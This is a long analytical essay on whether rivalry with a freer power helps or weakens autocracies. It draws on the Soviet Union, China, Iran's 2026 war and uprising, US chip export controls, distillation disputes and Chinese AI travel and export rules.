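Competition with the West probably gave Soviet leaders their strongest reason to attempt reform. But it did not make them open up politics before fixing the economy, or make them refuse to shoot. The case therefore supports the claim that a freer rival makes an autocracy more likely to fall, but it's a single case. Caplan himself says the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they basically count as one data point.

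### What China's leaders learned

China began opening its economy in the late 1970s, before Gorbachev took office, while the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. The Soviet collapse convinced China's leaders that they had been right to keep politics closed. In a December 2012 speech to officials, parts of which leaked, Xi Jinping said the Soviet Party fell because its ideals and convictions had wavered, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist.

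Zubok thinks the Soviet Union could have freed its markets and kept its authoritarian system, as China did. Beissinger doubts it because China had advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. About 80% of China's population was rural and had a tradition of family farming, foreign investors wanted its cheap labour, and the Cultural Revolution had weakened the officials who might have blocked reform.

Whichever of them is right about Moscow, China shows that an autocracy can coexist with a richer and freer country for decades without its elite giving up power. Many senior officials have sent their children to Western universities, and Xi's daughter studied at Harvard. Trade with its rival, the United States, also helped make China rich, which strengthened the regime. Beijing countered the demonstration effect mostly by raising living standards, a response that would be less convincing if growth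 stalled.

### Could a regime keep up without free inquiry?

China has stayed much closer to the frontier in AI than the Soviet Union did in computers. Its best models are only months behind American ones, despite their political training. This is good evidence that a regime can compete in an advanced technology without allowing free speech. But Chinese developers read foreign research, train on text from around the world and sometimes use the outputs of American models, so China's progress isn't evidence that a closed country could do the same.

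AI might let a regime import foreign ideas without exposing its people to the countries that produced them. A Soviet engineer who went abroad to learn about electronics also saw what the shops there sold. A future government could have AI systems read all foreign science and pass on only the technical parts, and with AGI it might produce most new ideas at home. Nobody has tried this, so it remains conjecture.

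Even then, foreign science would not have solved all the Soviet Union's economic problems. Brooks and Wohlforth note that its factories made some useless goods that still counted as growth. Better software could detect such waste, but officials would still have to admit it and close the factories.

AI could also make it more dangerous to fall behind. If two economies grow at the same rate but one is a year behind, the lagging economy is about 3% smaller at 3% growth and about 23% smaller at 30% growth. If AI sped up growth that much, which is far from certain, a regime could lose a good deal of power relative to its rival from a modest delay caused by censorship.

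### Could it control what people see, and whether they leave?

During the Cold War, Western radio stations broadcast to Soviet listeners, and the Soviet government jammed one of them, Radio Liberty, until 1988. A regime can use a chatbot more subtly, to answer awkward questions about life abroad instead of blocking them. Chinese models already give slanted answers to many political questions, but AI translation makes uncensored foreign sources easier to read for anyone who can reach them.

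An appealing picture of life abroad can survive on very little information. *There Was a Front*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison, retells a joke about a Soviet diplomat in Britain who learns that he can buy as much petrol as he likes without coupons. "Total anarchy," he sighs. Britain in the 1970s had serious economic troubles, but most Soviet people imagined it as a place where one could live normally. A regime may therefore find it hard to remove such a picture by censorship. It may do better by publicising the rival's real problems, if the rival has enough of them.

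Insiders are harder to shield than the public, because they need accurate information to govern. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would expose sceptics within a ruling party, but speculates that brain scans might. Language models that read officials' messages might find some sceptics, but an ambitious one would take care to write what everyone else writes.

There is better evidence that technology can make it harder to leave a country. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, which helped bring down their government. Today the Chinese authorities could stop a similar exodus earlier. Xinjiang's policing platform flagged people with links abroad, and a red Health Code could keep someone from travelling. Still, a regime may not want to stop everyone, since critics who emigrate no longer organise at home.

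### Would deterrence end conquest?

Nuclear weapons probably already prevent the conquest of states that have them. No country has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed from within.

North Korea's survival weakens Caplan's claim that freer neighbours would eventually overwhelm an isolated regime. The country is poor, closed and nuclear-armed, and its regime has lasted 78 years with substantial help from China. An authoritarian AI power that isolated itself in the same way would probably no longer be one of the two leading powers, but its regime might survive.

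Advanced AI could make conquest possible again if it let one side disable the other's nuclear forces. Caplan considered a related scenario, in which a country uses an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest of the world, and thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly for long enough. The present gap of a few months fits his view, though such a gap could matter more if progress sped up. AI might instead help defenders more than attackers, which would make conquest even less likely, but both possibilities are conjecture.

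If conquest is ruled out, a rival has to work through the regime's own weaknesses. The Soviet leadership faced a stagnating economy, needed Western credit and was unwilling to use mass violence. China has so far avoided stagnation, holds the world's largest foreign-exchange reserves, and is led by Xi Jinping, who regards Soviet restraint as a failure of nerve. A freer rival can therefore greatly affect whether a regime lasts, but a regime can learn to remove these weaknesses. It may not be able to keep them from returning, since that requires continued growth and successors who agree with Xi about the use of force.

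## Iran and other regimes under foreign threat

A perceived threat from a rival state can also help an autocracy survive by frightening the people who live in it. Regime insiders who expect an attack have reason to put off their quarrels. The government can call its critics foreign agents, and citizens who fear for their safety may accept arrests they would otherwise resent. Preparing for war also pushes a state to collect more taxes and keep better records, which it can later use against dissidents.

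But wars bring regimes down too. Military disaster in the First World War helped topple the Russian tsar. In 1941 Stalin ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion, lost vast territories when it came, and withdrew to his country house. Levitsky and Way describe in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* how a few colleagues went to see him uninvited. By one account they found him slumped in an armchair in the dark, apparently expecting them to arrest him. They did not arrest him, and Soviet communism lasted another fifty years.

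### A ruler with two enemies

*Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why a foreign threat might help a ruler. The model's three players are a ruler, a domestic opposition, and a foreign power that the ruler's policies harm. The ruler first chooses how much to spend on domestic security. More spending makes a revolt less likely to succeed but also makes holding office less rewarding. The opposition then decides whether to challenge the ruler. Finally, the foreign power sees who is in charge and decides whether to intervene. In the basic version, intervention always removes whoever rules.

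The foreign power intervenes only if it expects to avoid more harm than it would suffer by intervening, so its decision depends on who would rule next. Suppose the current policies do it 100 units of harm and intervening would do it 40. After an intervention, the opposition takes power 40% of the time. Otherwise another group takes power, and half the time that group is friendly to the foreign power.

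| Who is in power | Chance that intervention brings a friendly government | Harm avoided on average | Does the foreign power intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler, facing a friendly opposition | 70% | 70 | Yes |
| The ruler, facing a hostile opposition | 30% | 30 | No |
| The hostile opposition, after a successful revolt | 50% | 50 | Yes |

An opposition hostile to the foreign power therefore has no reason to revolt, because the foreign power would leave the ruler alone but would overthrow an opposition that won. In this case the ruler is certain to keep power.

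A friendly opposition doesn't have this problem, but the ruler can still protect himself by spending more on security. In the model, this spending reduces the harm he causes abroad. If the harm falls below about 57 units, the foreign power no longer gains by removing him, and the extra security also protects him from a revolt. Bocconi University's *When superpower barks dictators bite* explains the deterrent a little differently: more security makes intervention costlier. Under both explanations, the ruler enjoys office less but is more likely to keep it. The threat has no effect on a ruler who would have spent that much anyway.

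Research from Bocconi University suggests that this could explain why Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, concentrated his attacks on the opposition groups friendliest to the West instead of on ISIS. As long as ISIS might replace him, Washington had a reason to leave him in place. A ruler can also gain by encouraging influential people at home to hold views the foreign power dislikes.

The threat protects the ruler less if intervention might fail, as Di Lonardo and colleagues show in an extension of the model. If intervention succeeded only half the time, the harm avoided in the table would fall to 35, 15 and 25 units. A foreign power that would lose 40 units by intervening would then never do so, and a hostile opposition could revolt without fearing intervention. If intervention could never succeed, the threat wouldn't protect the ruler at all.

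A foreign power can also help a friendly opposition in advance, which makes a revolt easier and, at any given level of security, lowers the ruler's chance of survival. But in the model, the foreign power gives this help only if it will make the ruler spend more on security and so do less harm abroad. The people it helps may therefore face more repression.

The model leaves out the economic damage from sanctions and arms races, one of the main ways a rival might weaken a regime. It also predicts that the foreign power never attacks, because it assumes the ruler always knows how much security will prevent an attack, which real rulers often don't know.

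### Regimes born in revolution

Some of the world's most durable autocracies have faced powerful enemies from the start. Levitsky and Way examined all 355 autocracies established since 1900 and found 20 that came from social revolutions, including those in China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. In a social revolution, a mass movement violently overthrows the old regime, the state collapses and the new rulers set out to transform society. About 71% of these revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others. If a regime's chance of falling is the same every year, those figures imply a yearly chance of about 1.1% for revolutionary regimes and 5.5% for the rest.

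Strong ruling parties explain part of this gap. But even among party-based autocracies, revolutionary regimes were less than half as likely as others to collapse in a given year.

Levitsky and Way attribute this durability largely to war. Revolutionaries seize property, attack religious institutions or try to export their revolution, and their enemies at home and abroad fight back. Of the 20 revolutions, 17 led to a civil or foreign war. Regimes that survived these wars had a united elite, strong and loyal security forces, and few independent organisations left to oppose them. After Lenin fell ill, fear of the Western powers helped dissuade Trotsky from challenging Stalin, whom he despised. Cuba expanded its "ragtag army" from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000 because it expected an American-backed invasion.

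Foreign enemies also destroyed some revolutionary regimes. Finland's and Hungary's lasted only months, Cambodia's lasted four years, and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan lasted five. All four countries were small and exposed to attack.

Three other regimes, in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, softened their policies to avoid a fight. Bolivia's fell after 12 years and Guinea-Bissau's after 25, while Algeria's survived coups and a civil war. Of the remaining thirteen regimes, only Nicaragua's fell within 40 years, though a few are not yet that old.

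This pattern fits the theory, but it can't separate the effect of foreign enemies from that of revolution itself. Revolutionaries usually destroyed the old army and weakened landowners and churches, which would have made their rule more secure even without a threat from abroad. Only three regimes avoided a confrontation, and Levitsky and Way consider all three to be borderline cases of revolution. Most of the wars also came before or soon after the revolutionaries took power, while they were still building their armies and parties. A 77-year-old regime like China's might gain much less from a new enemy.

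### Measuring threat across countries

Statistical studies can compare many more countries, but researchers have to decide what counts as a threat. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) covers developing countries from 1980 to 2016. It combines six indicators into one threat score: whether a country had a rival, whether it was in a territorial dispute, whether it lay between two rivals, how many borders it had, how much its non-allied neighbours spent on their armies, and how long ago another state last targeted it in a military dispute. Territorial disputes contributed most to the score. The paper's measure of repression covers political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state.

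A one-standard-deviation rise in threat directly increased repression by 0.14 standard deviations. But threatened governments also became better at raising revenue, and governments that could raise more revenue repressed less. Artabe and colleagues argue that such governments can pay, train and supervise their police better, so fewer officers abuse people on their own initiative. These governments also have more reason to keep taxpayers content.

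This benefit is most likely where the state has trouble controlling its own police. It would do little for people the state orders its police to detain. In Xinjiang, where perceived foreign danger probably helped set off the mass detentions, a more capable state could detain more people.

Bak, Chávez and Rider (2020), in *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, measured foreign threat more simply, by whether a country had a strategic rival, even if the two weren't fighting. They found that rivalry increased unrest, challenges to the government and repression. They argue that a foreign threat may unite a regime's supporters while giving its opponents a chance to act. Artabe and colleagues point out a weakness in the measure, which is that a country with a rival gets the same score throughout, even though tension between the two rises and falls.

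Threats don't always strengthen the state, either. *Danger all Along* (Åsblad, 2022) studied autocracies between 1960 and 2009 and measured threat by military build-ups in neighbouring countries. Rulers responded by building a stronger state only where they shared power through institutions such as a legislature or politburo. Without such institutions, insiders had reason to fear that the ruler would use a stronger state against them. If this holds for China, Xi Jinping's concentration of power could weaken its response to an American threat, although its state is already very strong.

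These studies measure repression, unrest and state capacity, not whether regimes fell. More arrests can mean that a regime is in firm control or that it is in trouble.

### Iran's cameras and the January uprising

In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in custody after Iran's morality police detained her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. The government installed street cameras that used AI to find women who broke the headscarf rules, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules. By June 2026 women could appear in public without a headscarf, in what Ynetnews called a de facto retreat on enforcement. The cameras could identify women, but the state still needed people to punish them, and punishing so many risked another revolt.

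In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran. The twelve-day war that followed brought neither the regime's collapse nor real concessions, according to GIGA, a German research institute. FPRI's *Humiliation and Transformation* (2025) argues that the war damaged the regime's credibility, and that the regime responded with more repression and an appeal to nationalism. In mid-December, OSW's *Iran in crisis* (2025) judged that Iran had managed to stay stable at home.

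Ten days later, protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar. The currency had just fallen to a record low of about 1.45 million rials to the dollar. *Iran's political deadlock* (Vatanka, 2026) attributes this to chronic inflation, a large budget deficit, weak banks and "renewed geopolitical shocks". Foreign pressure therefore probably helped start the uprising, though many of Iran's economic problems had other causes.

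In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 of Iran's provinces, the largest protests since 1979. The regime put them down with live ammunition and help from foreign Shia militias. Keath and Rising (2026), in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran*, report that thousands died, while Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000. HRANA, a US-based rights group, counted more than 53,000 arrests, according to *Some Iranians fear the regime is now more entrenched*. Surveillance cameras hadn't prevented the uprising, and the regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot.

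### Iran at war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the country's senior leadership. His son Mojtaba succeeded him eight days later. A ceasefire agreed in June soon broke down, and in early December the US navy was still blockading Iran's ports.

The elite has held together, though it disagrees about how to end the war. In April The National's *Mystery over Iran's new leadership deepens as war reshapes balance of power* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought Ali Khamenei's death had exposed divisions that Khamenei used to contain. By August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported considerable unity on how to fight the war but sharp differences over its aims. President Masoud Pezeshkian has argued for a settlement, while the most extreme hardliners reject any talks. These arguments are within the regime,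 so they fit Levitsky and Way's definition of a cohesive elite, whose members may fight one another but rarely join the opposition.

The war has also moved power towards the security forces. In August Mojtaba Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the national security council. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman 2026) says the August appointments empowered a new group of hardliners. Rezaei has since given conservatives authority over energy, food security and infrastructure, which the civilian government used to run.

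It is unclear who is in charge. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) thinks the new supreme leader is consolidating his power, although he hasn't appeared in public since the strikes. On 5 December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the Guards were "calling the shots" and suggested that they could remove Khamenei. In *'They are calling the shots'*, Stephen N R (2026) notes that Ratcliffe didn't disclose his evidence, and that the appointments could equally be Khamenei's way of strengthening his position.

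If Ratcliffe is right, the war may have preserved authoritarian rule while starting to replace the regime. Geddes and colleagues define a regime partly by the group its leaders can come from. A system in which generals chose the supreme leader would differ from one in which clerics did, even if it kept the same name and flag.

Repression has continued throughout the war. Iran executed more than 40 people between the start of the war and mid-June and made many arrests, some over the January protests, according to Dawn's *War leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026). In August Khamenei gave command of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer street force, to Hossein Taeb, who had led it during the 2009 crackdown. He told Taeb to extend the force's presence in social life and use new technologies. Keath and Rising found no sign of new protests by late August, even though basic goods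 were becoming harder to afford.

Public opinion is much harder to judge. DW reported that the war had rallied many Iranians around the regime. But the regime bans opposition rallies and organises its own, so the crowds in the streets are weak evidence of how many people support it. Arab News' *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* quotes Azizi as saying that the leadership relied heavily on a "hardcore minority" during the war. NUS Middle East Institute's *The War Iran Won, and the Country It May Still Lose* argues that the grievances behind the protests have multiplied. By mid-April the war had damaged roughly 100,000 residential buildings.

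### How much Iran can tell us

Iran's streets may be quiet because of the war, or because the regime killed thousands of protesters and arrested tens of thousands only weeks before the war began. People may have stayed home because they feared the Basij, because bombs were falling, or because they had rallied to their government, and these reasons are hard to tell apart from outside. Without the war, the January killings might have kept people off the streets just as well, or the protests might have returned.

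The war killed the regime's leader and many of its commanders but did not bring the regime down. This is strong evidence that bombing alone may not topple a regime with loyal security forces, but weaker evidence that the attack made the regime safer than it would otherwise have been. Iran is also one of Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes, and its Guards had decades of practice suppressing protests. A military government with a divided army might have fallen.

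The quiet may not last, either. DW's *Iran at war* (2026) reported growing economic strain and social unrest beneath the apparent stability in June. Iran had looked stable ten days before the uprising began, too. Some Iranians fear that repression will get worse when the war ends. That happened in 1988, when the regime executed thousands of political prisoners as the war with Iraq was ending. Just Security compares this with Saddam Hussein's mass killings of Kurds and Shiites after his defeat in 1991, and with Slobodan Milošević's use of war in the 1990s to justify purges in Yugoslavia. Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years, but Milošević fell to a popular revolt in 2000.

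### When the rival can't easily invade

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could easily invade the other. In the model by Di Lonardo and colleagues, this removes most of the protection a foreign threat gives a ruler. A Chinese faction that wanted to replace Xi would have little reason to fear that American troops would then remove it. The United States could still support opponents of the Party, but the Party might respond with more repression.

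AI could weaken the effect further. In the model, a foreign threat raises a ruler's spending only if he wouldn't have spent as much anyway. If AI made surveillance and policing much cheaper, he would probably want a lot of both even without a foreign enemy. The threat would then add little to his security, though it might still help him justify the spending to everyone else.

Historical evidence is also mixed on whether a long rivalry keeps an elite united. Cuba's leaders still had a "siege mentality" in the early 2000s, after four decades of American hostility, but the United States was close by and had already backed one invasion. The Soviet Union faced the same rival for about as long and had survived a far worse invasion, yet by 1991 most of its elite was no longer willing to use mass violence to save the regime. A distant threat may stop uniting an elite once the people who remember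 the war have died.

Strategic rivalry is the statistical measure closest to competition between two AI powers, because it doesn't require fighting. Artabe and colleagues' score relies heavily on borders and neighbours, so China would score high partly for reasons unrelated to the United States. Bak and colleagues found that rivalry increases both unrest and repression, so its effect on the regime's survival is unclear. A rival therefore seems more likely to make an autocracy harsher than to make it permanent.

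Two AI powers could still threaten each other in ways that feel immediate. Rezaei has warned that if the war resumes, Iran will treat the data centres under construction in Gulf countries, many of them with American investment, as legitimate targets. Even without an invasion, attacks on data centres or power grids could give either power's leaders a visible enemy. A crisis over Taiwan could have a stronger effect, and would make Iran a closer comparison.

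Some officials also come to benefit from a long rivalry. Ahmad Zeidabadi, a political analyst in Tehran, wrote that Iran's hardliners oppose normal relations with the United States because "their survival depends on the existence of conflict and hostility". Security officials in an authoritarian AI power could have the same interest in keeping a rivalry going, even if it made the regime as a whole poorer or less stable.

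## US chip controls and the Party's grip on Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the United States has been withholding chips that Chinese companies need to train and run AI. If the controls work, the Communist Party will have weaker AI than it otherwise would. But the controls also give the Party a foreign threat to point to and a reason to bring its AI companies under closer control.

### Four years of rules and exceptions

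The first US rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build many of those machines, added their own restrictions in 2023. Such rules can work partly because few companies supply the market. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

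Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that fell just below the limits. One was the H800, which Washington banned in October 2023. DeepSeek still used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The next was the much weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

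In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop chips reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and for the next eighteen months companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

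A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Washington announced it just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and addresses a large gap in the controls, which let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they couldn't import. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because the US government suspects that chips pass through those countries to China, but qualifying American companies there are exempt.

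Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models, but the rule has already affected cloud companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

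Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Their share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. Pilz and colleagues found a higher share, 15%, for early 2025, but they counted supercomputers located in China rather than chips owned by Chinese companies.

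China's falling share doesn't prove that the controls worked, because American companies have been spending so much on data centres that it might have fallen anyway. Epoch AI's figure also counts only the chips that Chinese companies own, not those they rent abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power roughly a million H100s, have reached China despite the controls.

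Chinese AI developers say they are short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on these chips was a problem for his company and that money never had been. Lin Junyang, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research. Developers have some incentive to blame chips for falling behind, but admitting to a shortage also embarrasses a government that prefers to talk about self-reliance.

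China is still close to the frontier despite the shortage. Its best models are four to nine months behind, and the Stanford index found no clear American lead in performance, *Stanford Report* notes. Chinese companies have also started to adapt to domestic hardware. Remler writes that GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February, is compatible with Huawei's chips and scored just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding tests. The controls have most likely set China back some months. They may set it back further if the gap in computing power keeps growing, since companies that use AI to do AI research need chips for that too.

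### Surveillance needs fewer chips

A lag of a few months matters much less to the police than to Alibaba. Facial recognition runs on cheap chips, some of them inside the cameras, and Chinese police built most of their camera networks before 2022. Language models need more computing power, but how much depends on what the police want them to do.

Suppose an H100 runs a mid-sized language model, with 30 billion parameters active at a time, at about 30% of the chip's top speed. By a rough calculation, it can read around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A frame of video takes up about 250 tokens.

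| Task for the language model | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Read 25,000 tokens a day about each of the 12.7 million people who may be on police watch lists | about 740 |
| Read the same amount about all 1.4 billion people in China | about 81,000 |
| Look at one frame a minute from each of 700 million cameras | about 580,000 |
| Look at one frame a second from each camera | about 35 million |

The watch-list job would fit below the threshold in the November rule. A smaller model could do it with fewer chips, and the police could use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Using AI to read about everyone would take less than a tenth of the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis thinks have already entered China. Only analysing live video would need more computing power than the state could plausibly spare. So the controls probably do little to limit current police surveillance in China, but they could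 delay a system in which AI interprets the video from every camera.

A lack of money seems to limit the police more than a lack of chips does. Local governments pay for most domestic security, and tighter budgets after about 2021 or 2022 left them less room for discretionary spending, according to *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, RAND, 2026).

Security agencies can also draw on American AI without buying chips. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

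### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is attractive to anyone short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that after an American model answers a hard question once, a Chinese team can keep using the answer to train its own system. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

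On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

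Beijing gave two different answers. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said China's AI came from self-reliance. The commerce ministry said that distillation was common everywhere, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wanted a "computing power monopoly". It didn't deny that Chinese companies distil American models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies.

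Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

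Distillation weakens the chip controls, but its popularity suggests that they still have an effect, since a company with plenty of computing power would need it less. Even with distillation, a developer needs chips to train and run the new model. Distillation probably helps Chinese companies keep up, but it makes them depend on a foreign source that the Party doesn't control, and it has given the state a reason to inspect them. In September the internet regulator was reportedly checking DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary.

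### What began before October 2022

The Party was trying to make China self-reliant and to gain influence over private companies well before the chip controls. Some of these efforts have grown considerably since.

| | Before the controls | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| State money for chips | A national fund, set up in 2014 and enlarged in 2019 | A third round of 344 billion yuan in 2024, about as much as the first two together |
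| Influence over technology companies | Party branches, a 1% state stake in a ByteDance subsidiary (2021), the algorithm registry (2022) | Political rules for chatbots (2023) |
| Foreign travel | Limits on state-company executives, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics | Limits on AI staff at private companies, and on some of their relatives (2026) |
| Foreign influence | A counter-espionage law (2014) and an intelligence law (2017) | A broader counter-espionage law, and a public campaign asking citizens to report spies (2023) |

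The controls therefore did not prompt any of these policies. Earlier American pressure could still have prompted some of them. In 2019, Washington cut Huawei off from much American technology and put several surveillance companies on its trade blacklist. But the chip fund and Xi's distrust of foreign political influence both predate those actions.

DiPippo and colleagues describe how China's priorities under Xi have generally shifted from catching up economically towards national security and technological self-reliance. The government increasingly steers private companies by regulating them, taking minority stakes, maintaining a Party presence inside them and designating some as national champions. It also puts public money into investment funds, whose commitments have grown greatly since 2014.

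This has produced gains in technology and manufacturing, but corruption and short-term thinking have weakened the local funds. DiPippo and colleagues also warn that politics may make companies' decisions worse. If they are right, the Party's tighter control could itself slow Chinese AI.

Beijing has also turned down American chips. After Washington let H20 sales resume in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing was willing to give up some computing power, and with it faster AI progress, to become less dependent on the US, perhaps because it expected Washington to reverse its policy again.

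### Engineers who need permission to leave

The clearest new restriction on people is on travel. Some AI engineers at private companies had long had to report trips abroad but didn't necessarily need approval, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint in May 2026. This year the authorities began requiring approval for some leading staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) adds in *怕都跑去美國？* that the requirement is not a complete travel ban, and that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family.

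New exit rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. The rules let the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on technology exports and might endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that such terms are vague and easy to adjust.

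Chip controls don't explain the travel limits very well. The limits came after Washington had agreed to sell China better chips, and they are meant to keep people and ideas from leaving, not to address a shortage of hardware. Officials seem to have been more worried when the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal and barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while it investigated. People familiar with the travel policy told Bloomberg that it wasn't necessarily linked to Manus, though preventing leaks was an important aim.

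If Manus did matter, the US provoked the restriction by attracting Chinese engineers rather than by threatening China. An engineer who can get rich in California has a way out that most Chinese people lack. Requiring permission to leave removes it, and holding back a spouse or child makes it harder for someone on a business trip to stay abroad. The restriction may backfire, since Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks of restricting them.

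### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could need approval. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026).

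The draft rules have wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the rules were announced, even though the rules aren't final. Beijing can now see what technology these companies want to send abroad, and it may later be able to block the transfers.

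The draft may not be retaliation for the chip controls. The commerce ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The list gives this some support, because it also covers solar power and cell and gene therapy, which have little to do with American chips. China leads the world in solar manufacturing and has an ordinary commercial reason to protect it. The US had also set a recent precedent for restricting AI itself in June, when its Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted.

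### Chinese opinion under American pressure

The controls might also strengthen the Party by turning citizens against the United States. In survey experiments in China, the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that American criticism of women's rights there led people to rate those rights more favourably. He argues that the Party knows this can happen, and that its media selectively report foreign criticism that is likely to backfire. The Party could use the chip controls in the same way, by telling citizens that a foreign power is hoarding computing power to hold China back.

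But people can defend their country against a foreigner's criticism without becoming more loyal to its rulers. Most people in China will also never notice a shortage of data-centre chips, so the controls probably anger them less than an invasion or a tariff that closed their factory would. The effect on the elite may be larger. An executive who has lost access to Nvidia's chips has to rely on domestic suppliers and state funds, and so has more to lose by annoying the officials who control them.

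### Weaker tools, a firmer hold, or both

There is a reasonably good case that the controls weaken the regime in frontier models, but a poor one that they weaken it in surveillance. It is also hard to show that they strengthen the regime's hold at home. The Party's hold on AI companies has clearly tightened, but much of that was under way before the 2022 controls, and some of the newest measures respond to other worries.

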